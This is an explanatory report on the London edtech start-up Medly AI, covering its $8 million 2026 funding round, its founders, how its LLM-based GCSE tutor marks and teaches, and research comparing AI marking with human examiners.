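# Medly AI's $8 million funding round and its AI tutor for UK exam students

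## What is Medly AI, and what did it raise in August 2026?

Medly AI is a London company that makes an AI tutor, aimed mainly at pupils preparing for GCSEs and A-levels, the subject exams that teenagers in most of the UK take at about 16 and 18. The software marks a pupil's answers to practice questions and explains which marks the pupil missed. The pupil can then go over the topic with it in a written chat. The tutor runs on several large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from huge amounts of text, and often images, to generate replies to users' input.

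On 19 August 2026, Medly AI announced that it had raised $8 million in a seed round, an early sale of company shares to investors. UKTN's *AI tutor startup Medly lands £6m to scale exam prep platform* gave the amount as £5.9 million. Felix Capital, a London venture capital firm, led the round, and existing shareholders Eka Ventures and Ada Ventures invested again. Four angel investors, who put their own money into young companies, also took part. The Next Web's *Medly AI raises $8m to put an AI tutor in front of…* listed them as Andrey Dobrynin, chief executive of the investment platform InvestEngine; Al Giles, a venture partner at Creator Fund; Jean Hammond, a general partner at LearnLaunch, which backs education companies; and Hector Mason, a general partner at Episode 1.

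Sources disagree on what to call the round. Two days after the announcement, Felix Capital's lawyers published a notice, Latham & Watkins' *Latham Advises on US$8 Million Medly AI Series A* (2026). It gives the same amount and the same three firms but calls the round a Series A, which normally follows a seed round. The labels have no legal definition, and the disagreement probably comes from how people count, since Medly had already sold shares in a smaller round that one of its founders called a seed round at the time. Both labels refer to the same sale of shares, and the lawyers' notice confirms its size and lead investor from the buyer's side. Most of the press coverage can't provide this independent confirmation. UKTN and Salivio (2026), in *Medly raises USD $8 million to grow AI tutoring app*, printed nearly identical statements from the company and from Felix, so they were almost certainly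 working from a single announcement.

Salivio listed a government grant alongside the investors. The $8 million probably excludes that grant, because the money comes from a separate research contract that Medly won in June 2026, and Latham & Watkins mentioned only investors.

### What the money is for

Medly plans to recruit more students in the UK and to expand abroad, starting with the United States. According to Vestbee's *UK edtech firm Medly AI lands $8M to expand AI-powered tutoring* (2026), it has already launched preparation for the SAT, a test used in American university admissions, and intends to add two more products by the end of 2026. One is for the ACT, the SAT's main rival, and the other is for AP (Advanced Placement) exams, which test university-level courses taken at school. Medly's main selling point is marking written answers, so it has less to offer students taking the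 SAT and ACT, which are almost entirely multiple-choice. AP exams include essays and worked problems, which are closer to the work Medly marks in the UK.

Medly will spend some of the money on technology. It currently relies on what it calls a proprietary combination of seven LLMs, and The Next Web reported that it wants to build its own models for marking and teaching in the UK and Europe instead of renting general-purpose ones indefinitely. Tech.eu's *Medly AI raises $8M to bring AI-powered tutoring to more students* lists another use of the money, features for pupils who want to study beyond the exam syllabus before university. The funding will also support research into whether the tutor improves results, including a trial with more than 1,000 pupils. None of the coverage splits the $8 million between these aims or gives a valuation, so outsiders can't tell how large a stake the investors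 bought.

Felix Capital invests in consumer brands and business software. According to F4 Fund's online profile, *Felix Capital*, the firm was founded in 2014 and manages $1.2 billion. Its past investments include the food-delivery company Deliveroo, the oat-milk maker Oatly and the exercise-bike company Peloton. It usually puts between $1 million and $20 million into a company's first or second round, so Medly is a deal of ordinary size for it. Medly is the only company listed under education in the profile's selection of Felix's investments.

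Angela Chou led the deal for Felix. She joined the firm in 2020 after jobs at Meta, eBay UK and McKinsey, and has worked there with many consumer companies, according to Shoptalk Europe's *Angela Chou*. In a statement printed by UKTN, Chou praised the founders' personal stories and how quickly they had built the platform, and mentioned the "marginal cost of content creation". She presumably meant that producing one more practice question or explanation with software costs very little, while a human tutor charges for every hour. Chou also cited Medly's track record of effective exam preparation. The grade figures behind that record come from a survey of Medly's own users.

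### The founders

Paul Jung, the chief executive, and Kavi Samra, the chief operating officer, met at the age of 11 at Queen Elizabeth's School in Barnet, north London. It is a grammar school, a state school that selects pupils by an entrance exam called the 11-plus. Medly (2024) described their childhoods when it announced an earlier funding round. Samra grew up on a council estate (public housing) in Slough, a town west of London, and his family could not afford the private tuition many of his classmates had. Jung grew up on an estate in Northolt, west London, and often translated for his immigrant parents, who spoke limited English.

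Both went on to study medicine at University College London (UCL) and worked as tutors while they were students. Samra told London TechWatch, in *Medly AI Raises £1.7M to Make Premium Tutoring Accessible…*, that they had taught the children of more affluent families and had seen how much one-to-one teaching improved those children's attainment and interest. According to an older Medly homepage, *Practice with predicted papers*, Jung had helped more than 200 students.

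This is the story the company tells investors, and it is also the business case. A pupil whose family can't afford a tutor could have a cheap software one instead. Jung and Samra missed out on tutoring but still won places at one of the most selective state schools in England and then at a leading medical school. Their history shows that access to tutoring is unequal, but it is weaker evidence of how much a typical pupil from a poor family would gain from it.

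News reports usually describe the founders, Samra and Jung, as former doctors in the NHS, Britain's public health service. Samra's medical career is better documented. He qualified in 2021, worked in anaesthetics and taught at UCL's medical school. Jung took a doctorate in neuroscience before finishing his medical degree. He was still in his final year when the founders' old school, QE Barnet, published *Filling in the gaps*, apparently in late 2023, and he expected to qualify the following August. By mid-October 2024, Medly was calling both founders doctors who had left the NHS. If those dates are right, Jung can have practised for only a couple of months before leaving.

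### From a UCL incubator to the 2025 round

Jung and Samra began work in August 2023, with Jung writing the code and Samra running operations. Endole's *Medly Ai Limited*, a summary of company-register data, gives 1 September 2023 as the date of incorporation. After they had spent two months on development, Microsoft admitted them to its start-up programme and agreed to cover up to £150,000 of the platform's running costs. A month later they joined the Hatchery, UCL's start-up incubator in King's Cross, which paid their legal and accounting fees. According to BusinessCloud, residents there get free, tailored support and dedicated office space.

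Their first trial was at their old school. QE Barnet reported that the founders had signed up the Year 11 group, the pupils who sit GCSEs that summer, and were about to start work with the science department. The version they showed to teachers had a "teacher mode" that let them set homework, marked the answers and showed which topics a class found hard. The company has since concentrated on selling to students directly.

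Medly's first large investor was Eka Ventures, which Medly described as a fund focused on social impact. Eka's founder, Jon Coker, joined the board on 8 August 2024. At the end of September 2024, Medly had two employees and £916,820 in the bank, according to Endole.

In October 2024, Medly announced £1.2 million from a group of investors led by Eka, plus support "equivalent to £400,000" from UCL, Microsoft, Google and Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency. In February 2025, it announced £1.7 million. This later total seems to exclude grants and free computing. Samra told London TechWatch that Ada Ventures contributed £550,000, which together with the £1.2 million makes £1.75 million, and he listed Microsoft's credits (up to £150,000) and a £15,000 Innovate UK grant separately. The total could be mistaken for one that includes such support because the two October figures add up to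 a similar amount, £1.6 million.

So the £1.7 million was most likely all equity, and Eka's group had committed most of it in 2024. The register data fit this reading, since Medly issued new shares in November 2024 and January 2025, between the two announcements. The 2026 round, at £5.9 million, is about three and a half times as large.

Medly issued more shares in July and September 2025, and in July an investor named Ling Chou became a director. This may be Felix Capital's Angela Chou, though the only evidence is a shared surname and profession. If they are the same person, Felix was involved a year before its involvement became public, and some of the $8 million may have arrived in 2025.

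Sources disagree about when Medly launched. Tech.eu, UKTN and Vestbee all reported in August 2026 that it launched in February 2025. But the company's own post of October 2024 mentioned an "initial launch last year", meaning 2023, and claimed that the app had already helped more than 10,000 students. Startup Mag's *Revolutionizing Education*, on the £1.7 million round, put the figure at 25,000. The most likely explanation is that the company now counts from a later product. In early 2025 Samra described a free mobile app and a separate web app, Medly Exams, where students could sit full-length papers. February 2025 may be when Medly Exams started, or simply when the company first attracted wide attention. The date affects any claim about growth "since launch", because by February 2025 Medly was already about 17 months old and had tens of thousands of users.

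### The exams

Pupils in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take GCSEs (General Certificates of Secondary Education) at about 16, usually in eight to ten subjects, including English and maths. Scotland has its own qualifications. In England, grades run from 9, the highest, to 1, and a 4 is a standard pass. Pupils who stay on usually take three A-levels, and universities base their offers largely on A-level grades. Medly also covers the IGCSE, an international version of the GCSE, and the International Baccalaureate, a diploma that some schools teach instead of A-levels.

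Several exam boards, including AQA, Edexcel and OCR, set and mark these exams, and each school picks a board for each subject, so two pupils in the same town may sit different physics papers. Each board publishes a specification for every subject, which lists what the exam may test. Medly therefore ties its questions to a particular board and tracks a pupil's progress through each point of the specification. A general chatbot may explain photosynthesis well but include material the pupil's exam won't cover, or leave out a term that earns a mark.

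A mark scheme is the set of instructions examiners use to award marks. For a physics calculation, a pupil might get one mark for putting the right numbers into the right formula and another for the answer, so a pupil who slips on the arithmetic still scores something. The mark scheme for an English essay instead describes several levels of quality, and the examiner judges which description fits best. Two competent examiners can therefore disagree about an essay far more easily than about a calculation, and software has the same difficulty marking essays.

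Schools hold mock exams months before the real ones. Pupils sit these practice papers under exam conditions, and their own teachers usually mark them. After the real exams, each exam board sets the number of marks needed for each grade that year, so a one-grade rise can mean quite different numbers of marks in different subjects.

### Measuring whether a tutor helps

In English school policy, a disadvantaged pupil is mainly one who is eligible for free school meals, or was in recent years. This is a rough measure of low family income, and it misses some families who earn slightly too much to qualify.

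Asking users isn't enough to show whether a tutor raises grades, because pupils who choose to revise with an app for an hour a day might well have improved without it. In a randomised controlled trial (RCT), researchers randomly assign pupils, classes or whole schools either to use the product or to carry on as usual. If the trial includes enough of them, the two groups start out alike on average, so any later difference in scores larger than chance would produce is due to the product.

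Researchers express that difference as an effect size:

effect size = (average score with the product − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation (SD) measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. If the tutored group averages 52 marks, the other group averages 50, and the SD is 10 marks, the effect size is the 2-mark difference divided by 10, or 0.2. Dividing by the SD lets researchers compare trials that used different tests.

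The Education Endowment Foundation, an English charity that funds trials in schools, converts effect sizes into months of progress, or months of typical learning. An effect size of 0.2 is worth about three extra months. Parents and head teachers find this easier to understand, but the conversion is crude because it uses one scale for all ages. A 7-year-old's test scores rise much more in a year, in standard deviations, than a 16-year-old's, so for pupils of GCSE age an effect of 0.2 may amount to much more than three months of ordinary progress.

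## How does the tutor work?

A student starts a session on Medly by picking an exam board, a subject and a topic. In late 2025, Medly AI's website listed nine main subjects: English literature, English language, maths, biology, chemistry, physics, history, geography and economics. Availability varied by exam board. The software then shows an exam-style question, and the student types an answer or, on a tablet, writes it with a stylus.

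Typing works well for an English essay but is awkward for algebra, where much of the credit is for working. *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark* (Fox, Samra and Jung, 2026), Medly's own paper on AI marking, analysed 32,534 answers from the company's mock exams. About 44% of the maths answers contained handwriting, compared with 13% in physics, 10% in chemistry, 4% in biology and none in English. The software stored the handwriting as pen strokes and turned them into an image, which the AI model read directly.

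The student immediately gets a mark and an explanation of where they lost marks. Someone revising alone from past papers can look up the mark scheme, but has to judge whether their own wording deserves the mark, which is hard in a topic they don't yet understand.

A chat panel beside the question is meant to lead the student towards the answer with questions and hints instead of giving it away. Four of the 13 reviews on Medly's website praise this. One student wrote that the AI "would guide me to the correct answer and not tell me". Medly chose which reviews to publish, so they are better evidence of how the feature works than of how often it works well.

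Medly then records the result against the relevant point of the specification. As results accumulate, the software uses them to identify the student's weak topics and suggest what to practise next. In 2024, according to Medly, the app showed the syllabus as a map of islands that changed as the student's understanding grew.

### Practice modes, mock exams and the teacher dashboard

The website describes two study modes. Learn and Practice Mode is for learning a new topic or checking understanding after a lesson, and gives feedback as the student works. Exam Mode is for revision, and lets the student choose how long a session lasts and focus it on weak areas.

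Medly AI also has a mobile app. In late 2025 the company said the app was for quick multiple-choice questions, while the desktop version handled longer written answers, especially the questions worth four to eight marks that often come near the end of a paper. A computer can mark multiple choice from a fixed list of answers without any AI, so only students writing full answers really use the AI examiner. The two versions may now differ less, because Medly AI's newer App Store listing offers exam-style questions with immediate marking. The listing also includes Medly Open, which turns a university student's own lecture slides and readings into notes and practice questions. Those questions have no exam-board mark scheme, so the AI has much less to check an answer against.

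Medly's mock exams copy real exam conditions. Medly AI's *Medly Mocks 2025* set out the timetable for that year's Easter holidays, with papers in the three sciences, English and maths for two exam boards, AQA and Edexcel. Students had 24 hours to complete all the papers in a subject. Each paper was timed and could be attempted only once. "Medly's AI Examiner" marked the papers, and students received their marks, feedback and predicted grades on a results day, 20 April. Medly warned on the same page that the mocks "do not predict or guarantee" performance in the real exams. The warning is sensible, but it seems inconsistent with offering predicted grades.

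The page also advertised only 1,000 places. A few months later, Medly AI's job advertisement *AI/ML Engineer* said that more than 24,000 students had sat the company's national GCSE mocks, which AI supervised and marked. If both pages describe the same event, Medly either lifted the limit or never enforced it.

The teacher dashboard is the least clear part of the product. The early version the founders showed to their old school let teachers set questions from a large database or write their own. According to QE Barnet, the software would then match a teacher's question to a specification point in the curriculum, so that homework fed into the same record as a student's private revision. But two years later the website still listed Medly as available "for individual student subscriptions only" and asked interested schools to email. Some schools may well use a dashboard now, but the company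 wasn't selling one as a standard product in late 2025.

### The seven models

Medly has said little about what each of its seven LLMs does. In early 2025 Samra gave London TechWatch three examples: a "teaching theory LLM", a "mental state LLM" and a "progress tracking LLM". Samra contrasted this design with products that only put a new interface on ChatGPT. The job advertisement from mid-2025 also mentions a model for "language analysis", which could be a fourth role or another name for one of the three. One of the remaining models presumably marks answers.

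Judging by their names, the models may have separate jobs. A teaching-theory model might choose whether to give a student an explanation, a hint or an easier question. A mental-state model might detect from the messages that a student is bored or about to give up. Samra called this part a "neuroscientific assessment of motivation and engagement", but that phrase is too grand for software that has only what students write, how they answer and perhaps how long they take to go on. Like any competent chatbot, it could detect frustration in a message such as "I'm never going to get this".

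Medly probably rents its "seven LLMs" from large AI companies, rather than building them from scratch, and gives each a separate job through its instructions. The company had two employees in September 2024, a few months before Samra described the design, and training even one strong LLM from scratch takes a far larger team and far more money. One model could even fill several of the seven roles. Medly may also have fine-tuned some of the models, meaning it trained them further on its own examples. Medly AI's *AI & Software Engineering Summer Intern*, a more recent job advertisement, includes preparing data for fine-tuning among the intern's tasks, which fits the company's plan for its own marking and teaching models.

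Splitting the work between models can help. If one model marks and another chats, a student can't argue the marker into giving an extra mark. A cheap model can do the simple jobs, and engineers can test each part separately. But every extra step adds cost and delay, and mistakes in one step can affect the next. If the marking model marks a correct answer wrong, the next model may confidently explain an error the student never made.

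In its announcements, web pages and job advertisements, Medly doesn't name the models, explain how work passes between them or say what happens when their outputs conflict. Some education companies disclose more. Khan Academy's *Subprocessors Overview* lists the outside companies that handle personal data for the American non-profit, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and OpenRouter for its AI features. The list doesn't show which model does which job, but a school or parent can use it to see which companies may receive a child's data.

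Medly also hasn't published a test comparing its seven-model combination with a single good model. Fox and colleagues gave ordinary commercial models a one-line instruction, the question, the mark scheme and the student's answer, and the best of them agreed with examiners at least as closely as the examiners agreed with each other. This result is encouraging for AI marking in general, but it casts doubt on the claim that a tutor needs a special architecture, at least for marking. The combination might still be better at teaching. Medly could find out by giving the same student answers to both systems and asking teachers to compare the replies without knowing which system wrote them. The intern's job includes measuring the quality of tutoring, marking and content, so the company may already have some of the data.

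### Who checks the content?

Medly says on its website that experienced teachers check all its notes and questions against the exam board's requirements, and promises on the same page that "every question you encounter will be new". Both claims can be true if Medly prepares a large bank of original questions, has teachers check them and shows each student only ones they haven't seen. But if an AI writes questions on the spot, teachers can't check them before students see them. In 2024 the company advertised "algorithm-generated questions" that adjusted to a student's ability, and it hasn't explained how it makes questions now.

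Teachers can't check the chat in advance either, because the AI writes each reply while the student waits. Medly AI's American site, *Navigate SAT prep with your AI tutor*, says that "AI can occasionally make mistakes" and mentions "multiple safeguards" without listing them. Students therefore see checked material and unchecked chat on the same screen, and may not know which is which.

### How to build a tutor from an LLM

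Medly hasn't published its method, but most tutors of this kind have to perform the same few tasks. The following example is an illustration, not output from Medly. Its question and mark scheme come from Fox and colleagues, and the student is imaginary.

The question asks for the highest common factor (HCF) of 84 and 126, which is the largest whole number that divides exactly into both. It's worth two marks. One is a method mark for a correct approach, such as breaking either number into primes, and the other is an accuracy mark for the answer, 42. A full solution looks like this:

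84 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 7

126 = 2 × 3 × 3 × 7

The two lists share one 2, one 3 and one 7, so the HCF is 2 × 3 × 7 = 42.

Before the LLM receives the student's answer, the software looks up the question, its mark scheme and its place in the specification, and adds them to the model's instructions. Without them, the LLM would rely on its training data, which may reflect another exam board's rules. When a student chooses a question from a bank, the software can find this material with an ordinary database search. It's harder when a student types their own question, because the software must first search its notes for relevant passages to give the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Dartmouth's *AI Can Deliver Personalized Learning at Scale, Study Shows* (2025) describes a course assistant built this way, which based its replies on selected expert sources and which 190 medical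 students used in a neuroscience course. Retrieval makes an off-syllabus answer less likely, but the model can still misread a passage or add something that isn't there.

**Marking.** Suppose the student breaks both numbers into primes correctly, then multiplies 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 7 and writes 252. The method earns the first mark but the answer is wrong, so the student scores 1 out of 2. Fox and colleagues asked their models only for a whole-number score, which is enough to compare them with examiners. A tutor needs more detail because it has to tell the student which mark they lost.

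The marker also has to handle correct methods that the mark scheme doesn't mention. Another student might subtract 84 from 126 to get 42, notice that 42 goes into 84 exactly twice, and stop there. This shortcut is valid, although it doesn't use prime numbers. The marking instructions in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) require the model to give credit for a different method if it is clearly correct, and forbid it to invent criteria that the solution doesn't imply. That study also combined several models, but in a simpler way than Medly describes, by averaging the marks they each gave the same answer.

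**Diagnosing the error.** The student who wrote 252 has found the lowest common multiple, the smallest number that both 84 and 126 divide into. They can break numbers into primes but have confused the lowest common multiple with the highest common factor. A student who wrote 6 would also score 1 out of 2, but probably just forgot to include the 7. The software therefore has to look at the working, as well as the mark, to choose the right help. An LLM has an advantage here over older teaching software, which could usually recognise only the mistakes its programmers had listed beforehand. Its diagnosis is still a guess, so if the working is unclear, the tutor should ask how the student got the answer before explaining anything.

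A well-designed tutor starts with the hint that leaves the student the most to do, and gives more help only if that hint doesn't work. For the student who answered 252, it might first ask whether a number bigger than 84 can divide into 84. If that doesn't help, it could ask which primes appear in both lists. The last hint would be to multiply 2, 3 and 7.

A general-purpose LLM needs instructions to do this kind of guided questioning, because its developers trained it to be helpful and it tends to answer questions directly. Designers have to tell it to withhold the answer, and they usually give it the correct solution so that its hints are accurate. Students can get around this by asking for hints until only the answer is left. The questioning can also annoy students who have made a small slip or are revising the night before the exam, since they may have to answer five questions to get one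 fact. Trials are needed to find out whether hints teach more than answers.

**Updating the record.** The software now has to revise its estimate of what the student knows. A well-established way to do this is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson of Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It treats a skill as something the student either knows or doesn't, and allows for slips (a student who knows the skill gets a question wrong) and lucky guesses (a student who doesn't know it gets one right). After a wrong answer, the new estimate is:

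chance the student knows it = (K × S) ÷ [K × S + (1 − K) × (1 − G)]

K is the estimate before the question, S is the chance of a slip and G is the chance of a lucky guess. Suppose the software's initial estimate that the student could find an HCF was 60%, with a 10% chance of a slip and a 20% chance of a lucky guess. The wrong answer lowers the estimate to 0.06 ÷ (0.06 + 0.32), or about 16%. A right answer would have raised it to about 87%. The full method then adds a little for what the student may have learned from the attempt.

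Deciding what counts as one skill is harder than the arithmetic. Medly tracks progress by specification point, and the national content for GCSE maths puts primes, factors, multiples, the highest common factor, the lowest common multiple and prime factorisation into a single point. A record at that level would show the student with 252 as weak on all of it, when they were good at one part and confused about another. Someone who reaches 42 after three hints also hasn't shown as much as someone who got there alone, so a tutor that counts both answers as correct will overestimate its students. Medly hasn't said whether it keeps a more detailed record than the specification or how it counts answers that needed help.

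### Does it adapt to a student's "learning style"?

On its American site, Medly also promises tutoring that "adapts to your unique learning style". UKTN reported that the tutor bases its work on each student's learning style, and The Next Web reported that Medly's seven models were "tuned to read learning styles".

In education, the phrase usually refers to the idea that some people learn more when they are taught visually, others by listening and others by doing. People do have preferences, but preferring diagrams doesn't mean that someone learns more from them.

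*Learning Styles* (Pashler, McDaniel, Rohrer and colleagues, 2008) describes how to test whether matching teaching to a student's learning style works. Researchers would sort students by style, randomly assign them to different kinds of teaching and give everyone the same exam. If matching works, visual learners should do better with the visual lesson and auditory learners with the spoken one. If the visual lesson helped everyone, that would only show that it was a good lesson. The review found very few studies that met this standard, and several of those found no such pattern.

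More recent research gives slightly more support to matching teaching to learning styles. In *Is It Really a Neuromyth?*, Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger (2024) pooled 21 studies and found a small average benefit, with an effect size of about 0.3. But only about a quarter of the outcomes showed the pattern the theory predicts, in which each group does better with its own kind of teaching. They concluded that the benefits were too small and too rare to justify the effort. A tutor's claim to detect learning styles therefore isn't a good reason to pay for it. Medly hasn't published any evidence that its tutor can detect them, or that doing so improves results.

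The company may mean something less dubious. Tech.eu's version of the announcement refers to "learning patterns" instead of styles, and the features Medly describes in detail mostly respond to weak topics and wrong answers. Adapting to what a student knows has much better support than adapting to a learning style.

The best evidence for tailoring teaching to students comes from experiments comparing those with different levels of knowledge. Similar experiments tend not to support tailoring it to learning styles. *The Expertise Reversal Effect* (Kalyuga, Ayres, Chandler and colleagues, 2003) reviewed studies in which beginners learned more from detailed guidance, such as fully worked examples, while students who already knew the material did as well or better with less guidance. The student who wrote 252 might benefit from seeing one complete HCF solution before trying another question. The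 student who forgot the 7 would probably do better just trying again.

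## Can AI mark GCSE answers as well as examiners do?

Medly's own test suggests that AI can mark maths and short science answers as well as examiners do. The best models also matched examiners in English, but that result is based on only eight questions, and researchers who tried similar models on university essays got much worse results.

### Medly's test

Fox and colleagues published the test in June 2026. It used 32,534 mock-exam answers to 328 questions in English language, maths, biology, chemistry and physics. There were more than 8,000 answers in each science and about 6,000 in maths, but only 899 in English. Real students wrote the answers, so Medly also uses its customers' work as research data. About 15.3% of the answers included handwriting. Two qualified examiners independently marked every answer.

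The one-line instruction included no marked examples, and the models had no extra training on GCSE papers. Fox and colleagues also switched off "reasoning", the step in which a model works through a problem before replying. It can't be switched off in Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they set it to the lowest level. These choices kept the marking fast and cheap, but a more carefully designed AI marker might do better.

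Counting how often two markers give the same mark would be a poor way to measure agreement. On a 40-mark essay, marks of 24 and 25 reflect nearly the same judgement and marks of 12 and 32 don't, yet neither pair matches. Fox and colleagues therefore used quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which squares the gap between two marks so that large disagreements count for much more than small ones:

QWK = 1 − (average squared gap between the two markers ÷ average squared gap expected by chance)

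The chance figure comes from pairing each mark one marker gave with every mark the other gave, regardless of which answers they belong to. QWK is 1 when the two markers give identical marks and 0 when they agree no better than chance.

Suppose two examiners mark four answers to a 3-mark question. The first gives 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second gives 0, 1, 3 and 3. They differ by one mark on the third answer, so the average squared gap is 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25. Pairing each of the first examiner's marks with each of the second's makes 16 combinations, with an average squared gap of 3, so QWK is 1 − (0.25 ÷ 3), or about 0.92. If the second examiner had given the third answer 0 instead of 3, the gap would be two marks and the average squared gap would be 4 ÷ 4, or 1. The average across the 16 combinations happens to stay at 3, so QWK would be about 0.67, which is four times as far below 1 as before.

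Fox and colleagues calculated QWK for each question and then averaged the results, counting a 6-mark question six times as much as a 1-mark question. They compared two figures:

R_H = QWK between examiner 1 and examiner 2

R_A = average of QWK between the model and examiner 1, and QWK between the model and examiner 2

R_H measures how closely the examiners agree with each other, and R_A how closely a model agrees with them. These are the results for the best model in each subject:

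| Subject | Best model | R_A (model with examiners) | R_H (examiner with examiner) | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English language | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 | +0.10 (0.04 to 0.14) |
| Maths | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 | +0.02 (0.00 to 0.04) |
| Sciences combined | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 | +0.06 (0.04 to 0.07) |

The science difference is 0.06 rather than 0.05, presumably because Fox and colleagues subtracted before rounding. The confidence interval for maths starts at zero, so the best model may only have matched the examiners.

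Choosing the best model after seeing the scores also slightly overstates how good it is, because some of its lead will be luck. But the overall finding doesn't depend on the best models, since most models reached the examiners' level in maths and science, and models of all sizes did so in English. The gaps between models were widest in maths, where Google's Gemini models did better than OpenAI's. Fox and colleagues suggest that Google's training data may have suited GCSE marking better.

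On essays, the models differed mainly in how harsh they were. Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 came closest to the examiners' average mark, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma 4 26B were the harshest. A company can correct consistent harshness by adding marks back, if it has enough examiner-marked answers to measure it.

Marking 1,000 papers cost between $1 and $120 at list prices, depending on the model, or at most 12 cents a paper. Higher-priced models didn't reliably mark better. Claude Haiku 4.5 beat the much more expensive Claude Opus 4.8 in English, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite beat Opus in maths and science. These prices cover only the mark itself. A tutor that also explains the mark and answers questions about it will cost more to run, but marking is clearly cheap enough for Medly's rivals to offer it too.

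### What a perfect marker would score

Whether the table shows that the best models mark better than examiners depends on why the examiners disagree.

Suppose every answer has a true mark, and each examiner gives that mark plus a random error. Two examiners' errors both contribute to the gap between their marks, whereas the gap between an examiner and a perfect marker comes only from the examiner's error. So a perfect marker would agree with each examiner more closely than the examiners agree with each other, but its agreement score would still be less than 1.

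If QWK behaves like an ordinary correlation, working out the perfect marker's score is simple. Let T be the variance of the true marks (how widely they spread) and E the variance of each examiner's errors:

agreement between two examiners: r = T ÷ (T + E)

agreement between a perfect marker and an examiner: T ÷ √(T × (T + E)) = √r

Using R_H as r, a perfect marker would score about 0.81 in English, 0.92 in maths and 0.83 in science. The best models scored 0.75, 0.86 and 0.74, which is above the examiners' figure but below a perfect marker's in every subject.

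Old evidence suggests that examiners' errors partly cancel out, as this argument requires. *Review of Double Marking Research* (2014) describes a 1964 experiment in which four experienced teachers marked 290 biology scripts from the O-level, the exam that GCSEs later replaced. The teachers' marks correlated at 0.64 on average. When the researchers averaged the marks of pairs of teachers, the correlation between these averages was 0.84. Random, independent errors would produce about 0.78 for two pairs with no teacher in common, and the 0.84 may be higher because some of the pairs shared a teacher.

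The same reasoning can be used to estimate how well the models mark. If a model's errors are unrelated to the examiners' errors, its agreement with an examiner equals its correlation with the true marks multiplied by √r. Dividing the models' scores by √r gives correlations with the true marks of about 0.93 in English, 0.94 in maths and 0.89 in science. The equivalent figures for a single examiner are 0.81, 0.92 and 0.83. On these assumptions, beating R_H would mean that a model marks better than an examiner. But that conclusion depends heavily on the assumptions, which Medly's data can't confirm.

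One assumption is that the two examiners are equally good. If one examiner's marks correlate with the true marks at 0.95 and the other's at 0.70, their marks will correlate with each other at about 0.67 (0.95 × 0.70). A model whose marks correlate with the true marks at 0.85 will correlate with the two examiners' marks at 0.70 on average. That is higher than R_H, even though the model is a worse marker than the better examiner.

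Unlike a correlation, QWK falls when one marker is harsher than the other, even if both rank the answers in the same order. If one examiner is two marks harsh and the other is two marks generous, they are four marks apart, while a model in the middle is two marks from each. The model therefore gets a higher QWK, even if it is no better at telling good answers from weak ones. This could explain part of the lead in English, where examiners have the most room to differ in harshness.

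The "true mark" in this calculation is only the average mark that examiners would give. If examiners generally overrate long answers, a model that also overrates them will score higher as a result.

A better test would compare both models and ordinary examiners with marks that senior examiners had decided. Ofqual, which regulates exams in England, has already made this comparison for human examiners. It used "seeded" questions, for which an experienced moderator sets a definitive mark and which every examiner also marks as normal. Dickens reported in Schools Week that nearly half of students on an English literature paper did not get the grade that the definitive marks would have given them. An opinion article in FE Week used Ofqual's measure to estimate that only about 61% of GCSE English grades are the definitive ones. A marker can therefore match a typical English examiner and still give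 many students the wrong grade.

### Gaps in the data

The questions in Medly's test only imitate those in official papers. Two examiners marked each answer, and Fox and colleagues acknowledge that two people can't represent examiners as a whole. The English result shows the largest lead but is the least certain of the three, because it comes from just eight questions. Medly has published part of the data, so outsiders can check some of the work, but so far all the analysis comes from employees of Medly, which sells AI marking.

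The data also leave out many of the students and subjects Medly serves. All the maths and science answers came from Higher tier papers, the harder of the two versions. Weaker students usually take Foundation tier, and their answers may be harder to interpret. The data included no answers from English literature, history, geography or economics, which Medly offers and which all involve extended writing. Every English answer was typed, but most students write by hand in the real exam, so a model marking scanned scripts would first have to read pages of handwriting. Fox and colleagues also left out the seven-model combination that Medly's students use.

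### Why university essays look so much worse

In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, physicists at Durham University tested how well five LLMs marked several kinds of work. On 1,151 GCSE, A-level and textbook questions, the best model reached a QWK of 0.91 when given the correct solution. This fits Medly's results for science, though the test was easier because an older LLM had written the answers and most questions were worth only one or two marks.

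The researchers also tested the models on 55 essay scripts, each containing five short essays on subjects such as the interpretation of quantum mechanics. No model ranked the scripts in an order that reliably resembled the human one, but the five human markers hardly agreed with each other either. Their average rank correlation was 0.054, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. By the square-root rule, even a perfect marker would reach only about 0.23 with one of them, and a little under 0.5 with the average of all five. The researchers compared the models with that average, and the best model reached 0.15 when marking without guidance. That is poor, but with so few scripts and such inconsistent human marks, it is weak evidence about how well LLMs can mark essays that people can mark reliably.

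The Durham study also found that AI marks can look accurate even when the AI is poor at judging essays. When the researchers showed the models some marked examples, the average error of the models' combined mark fell from 13 marks out of 100 to about 3, while the human markers differed from each other by about 7. But the models were no better at telling which essays were stronger. They had learned roughly where marks tend to fall and gave marks close to that. QWK gives some protection against this, since a marker who gives every answer the same mark scores 0, so Medly's results can't be explained this way.

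LLMs still struggled in a larger study of essays that people mark more consistently. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) tested three LLMs on 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Nottingham and Manchester Metropolitan universities. The best QWK was 0.62 at Cambridge, 0.42 at Nottingham and 0.35 at Manchester Metropolitan. OPRAISE's *AI in University Assessment* and the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* describe the same study. According to OPRAISE, the models' combined mark fell in the same degree class as the human mark for 63% of assignments at Cambridge and 35% at Manchester Metropolitan.

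The main problem was that the models pulled marks towards the middle. If human markers put two assignments 10 marks apart, the models typically put them only about 3 apart. On average, the models gave nearly 12 marks too many to work that people had marked below 50, and nearly 12 too few to first-class work. Telling them to avoid this didn't help. Averaging the three models' marks didn't help either, because the models tended to make the same mistakes. All three erred in the same direction on 63% of assignments, compared with about 19% if their errors had been independent. Medly can't assume that adding more models to its combination will catch marking errors.

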